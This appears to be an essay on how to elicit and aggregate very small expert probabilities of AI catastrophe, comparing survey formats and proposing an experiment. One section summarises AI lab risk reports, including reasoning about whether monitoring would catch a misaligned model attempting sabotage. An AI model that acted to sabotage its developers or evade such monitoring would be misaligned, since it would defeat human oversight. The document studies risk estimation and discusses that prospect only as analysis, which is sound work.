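Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models are worth building while the data are so limited, since small changes in the inputs can produce large changes in the result. They saw more promise in combining several weak sources to get at least the order of magnitude right. Rounding 12% to 10% hardly matters by that standard, but rounding 0.2% to 1% still does because it makes the estimate five times larger.

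Models can also be useful when their totals are wrong. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. A bias that multiplies the estimated damage in every scenario by the same factor doesn't change how the safeguards rank.

### Which side of the line

When an estimate is compared with a threshold, most errors don't affect the decision, but a few change it. If a rule applies above 10%, it makes no difference whether an expert panel's figure is 30% or 35%. For the seven invented experts, though, the rule applies if the regulator uses the mean (10.2%) but not if the regulator uses the median or the geometric mean. The mean exceeds 10% only because one expert answered 50%. If that expert believed 48% and rounded up, the unrounded mean is 9.9%, so one expert's two-point rounding determines whether the rule applies.

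Round thresholds make this worse because people favour round answers. Experts who believe 8% and 12% may both write 10%, so a rule for risks "above 10%" and a rule for risks of "10% or more" can give very different results for the same group. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 18 of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues studied had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but that count depends on the choice of threshold.

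Rounding an estimate by less than one percentage point can change a decision if it moves the estimate into a different category. Suppose a laboratory may release a model whose risk is "low" but not one whose risk is "moderate", and "moderate" starts at 1%. If an expert rounds 0.2% up to 1%, the laboratory will hold the model back.

Other industries use risk thresholds too low to test with a survey that accepts only whole percentages. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology that American aviation rules require failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The smallest nonzero whole percentage, 1%, is ten million times as large as one in a billion.

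Thresholds for AI often quantify the harm but not its probability. California's law on frontier AI, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, concerns risks that could "plausibly contribute" to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They also point out that a regulator who wants to rule out an unacceptable risk needs an upper bound, but a model that covers only some of the ways harm could occur gives something closer to a lower bound. A total below the threshold may only mean that the modellers left out a scenario.

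### Polling the staff

Anthropic has used staff polls to help decide whether its models have reached a dangerous level of ability. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it asked seven researchers whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. None thought so, according to the system card, Anthropic's document describing the model and its tests. Six of the seven also estimated how much more productive the model made them: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. All six answers are multiples of five, and the highest raises the mean to 37.5%, while the median is 25%.

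A yes-or-no question gives very little information about risk, because a researcher who sees a 2% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague and one who sees a 45% chance would both answer no.

In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees in a multiple-choice poll whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the poll and found that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who chose it could have believed the probability was anywhere from 0% to just under 50%.

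That option was too coarse to support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. If the chance of a drop-in replacement were 49%, the replacement would have to lead to catastrophe less than about 2% of the time to keep the overall chance of a resulting catastrophe below 1%. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write any percentage.

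Five of the 16 at first chose a higher option. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again, so the final count was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but noted that following up only the answers that imply higher risk can bias the result downwards. The table containing the key question was also labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which METR thought might lead employees to understate what the model could do. These influences would all tend to push the answers in the same direction, unlike rounding.

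METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. In its own tests, the model had been incapable of such work, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing anyone completely, a possibility that the question about drop-in replacements would miss even with a finer answer scale.

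### Ratings in words

Anthropic states its overall conclusions about risk in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for previous models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the rating for Claude Fable 5 as "very low" too. The rating therefore stayed at "very low" even though Anthropic had acknowledged an increase in risk.

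In August, Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "our increased uncertainty". Greater uncertainty can justify a higher estimate. Someone who was sure that a risk was 0.1%, and now sees a one-in-ten chance that it is 5%, should raise their estimate to about 0.6%.

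But uncertainty didn't change every rating. In the same August report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", although it was less confident in that rating because its best tests had become too easy for the models (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The rating alone doesn't show this drop in confidence.

Verbal ratings can also hide improvements. A laboratory might rate two successive models "low" even if the second broke the rules in tests a tenth as often as the first.

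Anthropic attached no number or range to its ratings. "Low" could mean twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times as much. "Risk" may also combine the probability of a disaster with its severity, in which case the ratings would not correspond to probabilities alone.

Intelligence agencies have dealt with a similar problem by publishing the probability range that each of their likelihood terms covers. Friedman and colleagues used the American ranges, from the 2015 guidelines, in their rounding test. British analysts use a similar "yardstick".

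| American term | Range | Closest British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

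Fixed ranges let readers check an argument that combines several verbal judgments. In its August report, Anthropic argues that it would probably stop a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) from causing certain kinds of catastrophe. A harmful model would likely make several attempts, many of them would likely happen where Anthropic monitors its systems, Anthropic would likely detect at least one, and it would then likely prevent the harm. If "likely" meant 55% to 80%, as it does on the American scale, the chance of all four would be between 0.55^4 and 0.8^4, or 9% to 41%, so Anthropic would probably fail. Anthropic gives evidence for each step and may mean something much stronger by "likely". If each step had a 95% chance, the chance of success would be 81%.

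Neither agency's table would help much with small risks. The British one puts one in a million and 4% in the same category, and the American one has no term for anything below 1%, so it could not describe the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 0.08%. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a scale for AI with likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude. These bands can separate 0.1% from 1%, but are still too coarse to multiply safely. If an expert can place the probability of each of three steps only within a tenfold band, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest.

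## Ways of asking that keep more information

A better question would let AI safety experts express a risk of 0.01%. It would also draw fewer focal answers, avoid suggesting an answer, and get roughly the same answer from the same person a few weeks later. Nobody seems to have found a format that does all four, and most of the evidence comes from surveys about health.

### Typing a number or clicking on a line

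*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) compared three response formats in a survey of 5,366 people from a representative Dutch panel. The 18 questions covered the next day's weather and health events, such as dying within ten years or catching the flu without a flu shot. The researchers randomly assigned 1,801 people to type a number from 0% to 100%, and 1,787 to click on a line from 0% to 100%. The other 1,778 clicked on the same line and could then refine their answer on a magnified view of the half percentage point on either side of their click.

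The table gives the share of answers that were 50%, 0% or 100%, after rounding to the nearest whole percentage.

| Answer | Typed number | Line | Line with magnifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| 0% | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| 100% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Any of these | 32% | 15% | 20% |

Without the rounding, the share of focal answers falls from 31% to 5% on both lines. But the computer recorded each click to two decimal places, so it might record 50.13% for someone who aimed at 50%. Even the rounded shares may slightly understate how many people meant to give a focal answer on the lines, because a slightly careless click can land on 49% or 51%. The data are public, so anyone could check this by counting all the answers from 48% to 52%.

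Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested whether the lines had only replaced round numbers with noise by comparing people's answers with facts about them. Older people should give themselves a higher chance of dying within ten years, and the correlation with age was 0.43 for typed numbers, 0.49 for the line and 0.47 for the line with a magnifier. People who think they are likely to catch the flu without a shot should be more likely to get one, and the correlations with getting a shot over the next four months were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.31, in the same order. Most correlations didn't differ detectably between formats, but where typed numbers and a visual scale differed, the visual scale had the stronger correlation.

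We can learn almost nothing about very small probabilities from those correlations. Answers rounded to whole percentages still correlated almost perfectly with the originals, even though rounding would change an answer of 0.01% to 0%.

Answering on a plain line may also pull estimates towards the middle. In Bruine de Bruin and Carman's published figures, the average on the line was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than the typed average on all nine questions where typed answers averaged below 23%, and it was lower, by up to 5 points, on all four questions where they averaged above 50%. For example, the average estimate of the chance of catching the flu and dying of it without a shot was 11.8% when people typed and 14.0% when they clicked. Bruine de Bruin and Carman themselves saw no systematic differences between the averages. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) describe a similar *central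 tendency bias* in judgments of physical quantities: people overestimate short lines and underestimate long ones. Such a pull would raise most estimates of extinction risk.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman also gave everyone an 11-question numeracy test. When people typed their answers to the probability questions, those who scored below the median on the test answered 50% on 15% of the questions, compared with 10% for everyone else. With the line, those shares fell to 10% and 7%. Answers correlated with health and behaviour in both groups, and neither group's answers were consistently more valid. AI researchers would presumably score near the top of such a test, so the smaller drop is the better guide to how a line would affect their answers. The more numerate group also answered 0% less often with the line (5% of answers, down from 12%).

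Half of the participants had to explain some of their answers. They could say that a number was a good estimate, that they had no idea, or that "no one can know the chances". Less numerate people chose the last explanation for 64% of the answers they had to explain, and more numerate people chose it for 51%. A survey of AI experts could ask the same follow-up question whenever someone answers 50%, to separate real estimates from answers that mean "don't know".

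Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend the plain line, which participants also liked slightly better than the magnifier. The plain line makes sense for the chance of catching the flu, but it is too coarse for very small probabilities. On a line 500 pixels long, each pixel covers 0.2 percentage points, so 0.01% is a twentieth of a pixel from the end.

### Magnifying the low end

Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues introduced the magnifier scale in 2000 for risks below 1%. It had a magnifying glass over the bottom of the line, with a logarithmic scale from 0% to 1% inside it. They tested it on 207 people. About half were veterans and their relatives, and the rest were university staff and students. Participants judged six events on the magnifier, on two ordinary lines and in the 1-in-X format, then repeated this about two weeks later.

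The median estimate of the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on an ordinary line and 1 in 100,000 with the magnifier. The magnifier didn't affect judgments of common events, such as catching a cold. Answers given two weeks apart with the magnifier had a correlation of 0.55, about the same as on the ordinary lines. The 1-in-X format did worse than the others on every measure, including how well people's numbers matched their own ranking of the six events. This is a reason to be cautious about replacing percentages with 1-in-X, even though it can express small numbers well.

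In later experiments, reported in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005) found that the magnifier biased people's estimates downward, for likely events as well as unlikely ones. The effect appeared in undergraduates and in 222 patients with high blood pressure, who judged their own chances of a heart attack or stroke. People apparently took the magnifier as a sign that small answers were normal. The choice of scale made no difference when the researchers gave undergraduates the actual risk figures, but no such figures exist for AI catastrophe.

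The drawing can also mislead, because the scale is linear outside the glass and logarithmic inside it. *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, a web page about communicating medical risks, warns that people may see a cut in risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 as equal to a cut from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The first cut prevents ten times as many cases.

A two-step version avoids much of this. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) asked people how likely they were to catch H1N1 flu and to die of it. Everyone answered on an ordinary line, and only those who chose a point between 0% and 1% then saw that range magnified. People gave fewer answers of 0%, and their more exact answers better predicted their attitudes and reported behaviour. Since nobody sees the magnifier before giving a first answer, it can't pull down estimates above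 1%. But it can't help an expert who believes the risk is 0.1% and clicks on 2%, because that expert never reaches the second step.

### Typed decimals and logarithmic sliders

The simplest way to collect small probabilities is to let people type decimals, but few do so unprompted. On the first question in the Dutch survey, about cloudy weather, only two of the 1,801 people who typed their answers used a decimal. Practice may help people use more of the scale. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that volunteers in the Good Judgment Project used an average of 22 different probabilities each in the project's second year and 30 in each of the next two. Less committed volunteers may have left in the meantime, which could also explain the increase.

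A survey could also invite decimals. Kauk told language models to "use as many decimal places as you need", and a similar instruction would be easy to add to a survey of people. Including an example such as "0.03%" would make the instruction clearer but might bias respondents toward that number.

On a *log-odds slider*, equal distances stand for equal ratios of odds. The main evidence for using one is old and indirect. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966), participants given new evidence usually changed their estimates less than Bayes's rule required. Their estimates came closest to the rule when they gave odds on a logarithmic scale. The experimenters could calculate the correct answers to those problems, so the result may not carry over to estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe.

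A log-odds slider also needs end points, because log-odds run to infinity in both directions. Whoever picks the end points also picks the middle:

| Lowest answer | Highest answer | Middle of the slider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 in a million | 50% |

If people are drawn to the middle of a slider, as they may be on an ordinary line, someone who believes a risk is 1% will give a lower number on a slider that starts at 1 in 100 million and a higher one on a percentage line. Hiding the handle until the person clicks would remove one hint about where to start. Researchers could also vary the lower end at random and check whether the answers move with it.

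### Starting with the order of magnitude

A commenter on Morris's post proposed asking for the order of magnitude before the number. An expert would first choose a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then a number within it. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.2% would choose that range and then write 1 in 500. This makes people think about the range, which matters most because choosing the wrong one is usually a much bigger error than rounding within the right one.

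Experts shown a list of ranges might still choose by position without much regard for the numbers, as the forensic clinicians in Slovic and Monahan's study seem to have done with their list. An interviewer could avoid showing a list by asking "Is it more or less likely than 1 in 100?" and moving up or down by factors of ten. The starting point might influence the answer, so the interviewer should vary it between experts.

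Morris describes a related method from research on perception, in which people say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. The interviewer derives a number from these comparisons, so the expert doesn't have to produce a tiny one, but the result can be wrong if the expert misjudges the familiar risk. Suppose an expert thinks lightning kills 1 person in 1,000 and that AI extinction is slightly less likely. The interviewer knows that lightning kills about 1 in 300,000 and records the expert's estimate as below that figure, although the expert believes the risk is close to 1 in 1,000.

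Showing experts the true frequencies prevents this misunderstanding but could suggest tiny answers, as the public survey's list of rare events may have done. Experts could instead be asked to estimate the frequency of each reference event before they make the comparisons. These estimates would also show who has a poor grasp of small probabilities. The commenter on Morris's post wondered how the tournament's results would change if such people counted for less.

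### Bets and probability wheels

In interviews, an analyst may use a *probability wheel*, a disc with a coloured sector of adjustable size. Like a draw from an urn, the wheel gives the expert a chance event to compare with the event in question. The analyst adjusts the sector until the expert is equally willing to bet on a spinner landing on the colour and on the event happening. This should cancel out probability weighting, whereas asking for the cash price of a bet does not. But a wheel is impractical for a risk of 0.01%, because the sector would span only 0.036 of a degree.

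Researchers can also pay people according to a scoring rule. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, studied a version in which a better score brings a higher chance of winning a fixed prize instead of more cash. In theory, people then do best by reporting their true beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk.

But the reward for honesty almost disappears when probabilities are near zero. The forum post *Is there a nice way to bet on large-evidence, small-probability differences?* points out that ordinary bets encourage people to be right only to within a few percentage points. Suppose an expert believes 0.1%, and a researcher pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. Saying 1% instead costs the expert $100 × 0.009² on average, which is less than one cent. A logarithmic rule worth $100 per natural-log unit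 raises that average loss to 67 cents, but an expert who honestly said 0.1% would lose about $690 if the event happened.

### The four-part question

The IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a structured elicitation that Murray and colleagues used for their models of AI risk. Each expert answers a question with four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
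3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first is meant to make people consider reasons on both sides before they settle on a number. The range also lets experts record their uncertainty separately from their best guess.

However, giving extremes can distort an expert's best guess. An expert who gives 0.01% and 3% as the extremes and then averages them will say 1.5%. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.17%, about one-ninth of that.

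Standardising the ranges can also produce negative probabilities when estimates are near zero. Experts choose their own level of confidence, so analysts usually stretch or shrink each range to a common level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 2%, with a range of 0.5% to 10% and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The new lower end is 2 − 1.5 × 1.5, or −0.25%. The same calculation in log-odds gives a range from about 0.25% to 21%.

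An expert's confidence in a range is also hard to interpret when the range is for the probability of a one-off event. Someone could eventually check whether a range contained the number of ransomware attacks in 2027, but no observation will reveal the "true" probability of extinction. For such events, the protocol has a three-part version that omits the question about confidence.

The table compares the formats. "Unclear" marks a lack of good evidence for small risks.

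| Format | Can people express 0.01%? | Fewer focal answers? | Answer it may suggest | Do repeated answers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed percentage | Yes, but few type decimals | No | 1% as the smallest | Unclear |
| Line from 0% to 100% | No | Yes, about half as many | Towards the middle | Moderately |
| Magnifier for 0–1% | Yes | Fewer zeros in the two-step version | Low, unless in two steps | Moderately |
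| 1-in-X | Yes | Unclear | Depends on the examples | Less than on a line |
| Log-odds slider | Yes | Unclear | Middle of the chosen range | Unclear |
| Order of magnitude, then number | Yes | Unclear | Middle of the list | Unclear |
| Comparison with known events | Yes | Unclear | Near the listed events | Unclear |
| Probability wheel | No | Unclear | Too high for tiny risks | Unclear |
| IDEA question | Yes, if decimals are allowed | Unclear | Midpoint of the extremes | Unclear |

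For a survey that has to go out next month, the two-step magnifier is the best-supported option. Inviting respondents to type an answer, with decimals if they wish, is a reasonable substitute. With either method, respondents can also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible.

### Checking whether an expert's answers fit together

An interviewer can check an expert's estimates for contradictions even when the right answer is unknown. The simplest check is to also ask for the *complement*, the chance that the event won't happen. An expert who gives a 1% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of survival has left 4% unaccounted for. It is better to ask the two questions some time apart, so that the expert doesn't just subtract the first answer from 100%.

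Passing this check doesn't rule out a bias towards 50%. If an expert who believes the risk is 1% answers 5.9%, the same bias will turn 99% into 94.1%, and the two answers will still add up to 100%.

Asking about two time horizons gives more information than asking about one. The chance of a catastrophe within twenty years can't be lower than the chance within ten. If the yearly risk is constant, a probability of p over ten years implies 1 − (1−p)² over twenty, so 1% becomes 1.99%. An expert who says 5% for both either thinks the danger will be over after ten years or hasn't taken the deadline into account, and a follow-up question can show which.

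Bruine de Bruin and Carman's survey allows a rough version of this check, because everyone estimated their chance of dying within 10 years and within 20. The middle column below is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations of the 10-year answers, assuming that each person's yearly risk stays constant.

| Format | Average 10-year answer | Implied 20-year average | Actual 20-year average |
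|---|---|---|---|
| Typed number | 24.0% | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Line | 24.6% | 37.7% | 34.7% |
| Line with magnifier | 23.8% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

People's risk of dying rises as they age, so the actual averages should all be higher than the implied ones. Only the typed answers pass this check, and only barely. Typing a number therefore did slightly better here than clicking on a line, which was not the case for the correlations with health and behaviour.

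Experts can also contradict themselves about severity. The 2022 tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, which would require at least 99.99994% of people to die. Another commenter on Morris's post suspected that many forecasters had been thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%, and proposed asking about several levels in between. An expert who gives the same probability for every level probably hasn't distinguished between them.

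A survey can also show people what their answers imply and let them revise. If an expert puts extinction from any cause at 2.1% and extinction from AI at 2%, the survey could show that AI then accounts for 95% of the total risk. This catches mistakes, but people may fix a contradiction by changing whichever number is easier, so the organisers should keep the original answers too.

Finally, researchers can ask the same people in two formats and publish both results. This needs far fewer experts than comparing separate groups, because each person's general level of worry affects both answers. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude and a correlation of 0.55 between the formats, the figure Woloshin and his colleagues got for repeated answers on the magnifier. Then about 175 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold shift, compared with 780 split between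 two groups. The weakness is that an expert who remembers writing 1% will write "1 in 100", and the formats will seem to agree.

### An experiment with AI safety researchers

Finding out how much the format matters for AI safety researchers would require assigning them to formats at random. Giving different AI researchers different forms of a question is practical. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave some respondents questions with a fixed date and others questions with a fixed probability.

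The experiment needs four groups, who would answer as follows:

- by typing a percentage, with decimals allowed
- in the 1-in-X format, without examples
- in the 1-in-X format, after seeing examples down to 1 in 10 million
- on a log-odds slider

All participants would estimate the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Since many researchers already have a number for that, they should also estimate something less familiar, such as the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack kills more than 10,000 people by 2035. A third question, about a rare cause of death with a known frequency, would show which format gives the most accurate estimates for that question.

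The outcome measure is the base-10 log-odds of each answer, so a difference of 1 between two groups' averages means a tenfold difference in the odds. The three comparisons to plan in advance are 1-in-X without examples against percentages, which isolates the effect of the units; the two 1-in-X groups against each other, which isolates the effect of the examples; and the slider against percentages, which tests the slider.

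The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the answers in log-odds and d is the shift to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, z₂ is 0.84. With three comparisons, dividing the usual 5% significance level by three keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, and makes z₁ 2.39.

The value of s is uncertain. In the AI Impacts survey, Kauk gives a median of 5% and a 95th percentile of 70%. These are 1.65 apart in log-odds, so s is about 1.0 if the answers follow a bell curve on that scale. This estimate uses only the upper half of the answers because the lower half runs down to 0%. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) found that the 95th percentile for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament was 489,000 times the 5th, which makes s about 1.7. Grilo left out the zeros and combined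 superforecasters with experts, so AI safety researchers alone might disagree less.

| Standard deviation (s) | People per group to detect a tenfold shift | Threefold shift | Twofold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 21 | 92 | 232 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 207 | 520 |
| 1.73 | 63 | 276 | 692 |

With the middle assumption, detecting a tenfold shift would take 192 researchers in total. That is more than the 119 who answered the two 2021 surveys of people working on long-term AI risk, but fewer than the 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' study. Detecting a twofold shift would take more than 2,000, so the experiment could find a large distortion but couldn't rule out a modest one.

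Researchers should decide how to handle answers of 0% before they collect the data, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. If a tenth of one group writes 0%, counting those answers as one in a billion instead of one in a million lowers the group's average log-odds (base 10) by 0.3, so the analyst's choice alone halves the odds. It is better to ask everyone who writes 0% whether they mean "impossible" or "too small to bother with", and to ask for a number if they mean the latter. The researchers should also compare the groups' medians, which stay the same however far below the other answers the zeros are placed.

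Surveyors comparing the 1-in-X format with percentages should also count how many people abandon each version of the survey. If the 1-in-X format is as hard to use as Woloshin and his colleagues found, the least confident respondents may drop out of that version. The remaining answers would then differ from the percentages even if the format changed nobody's estimate.
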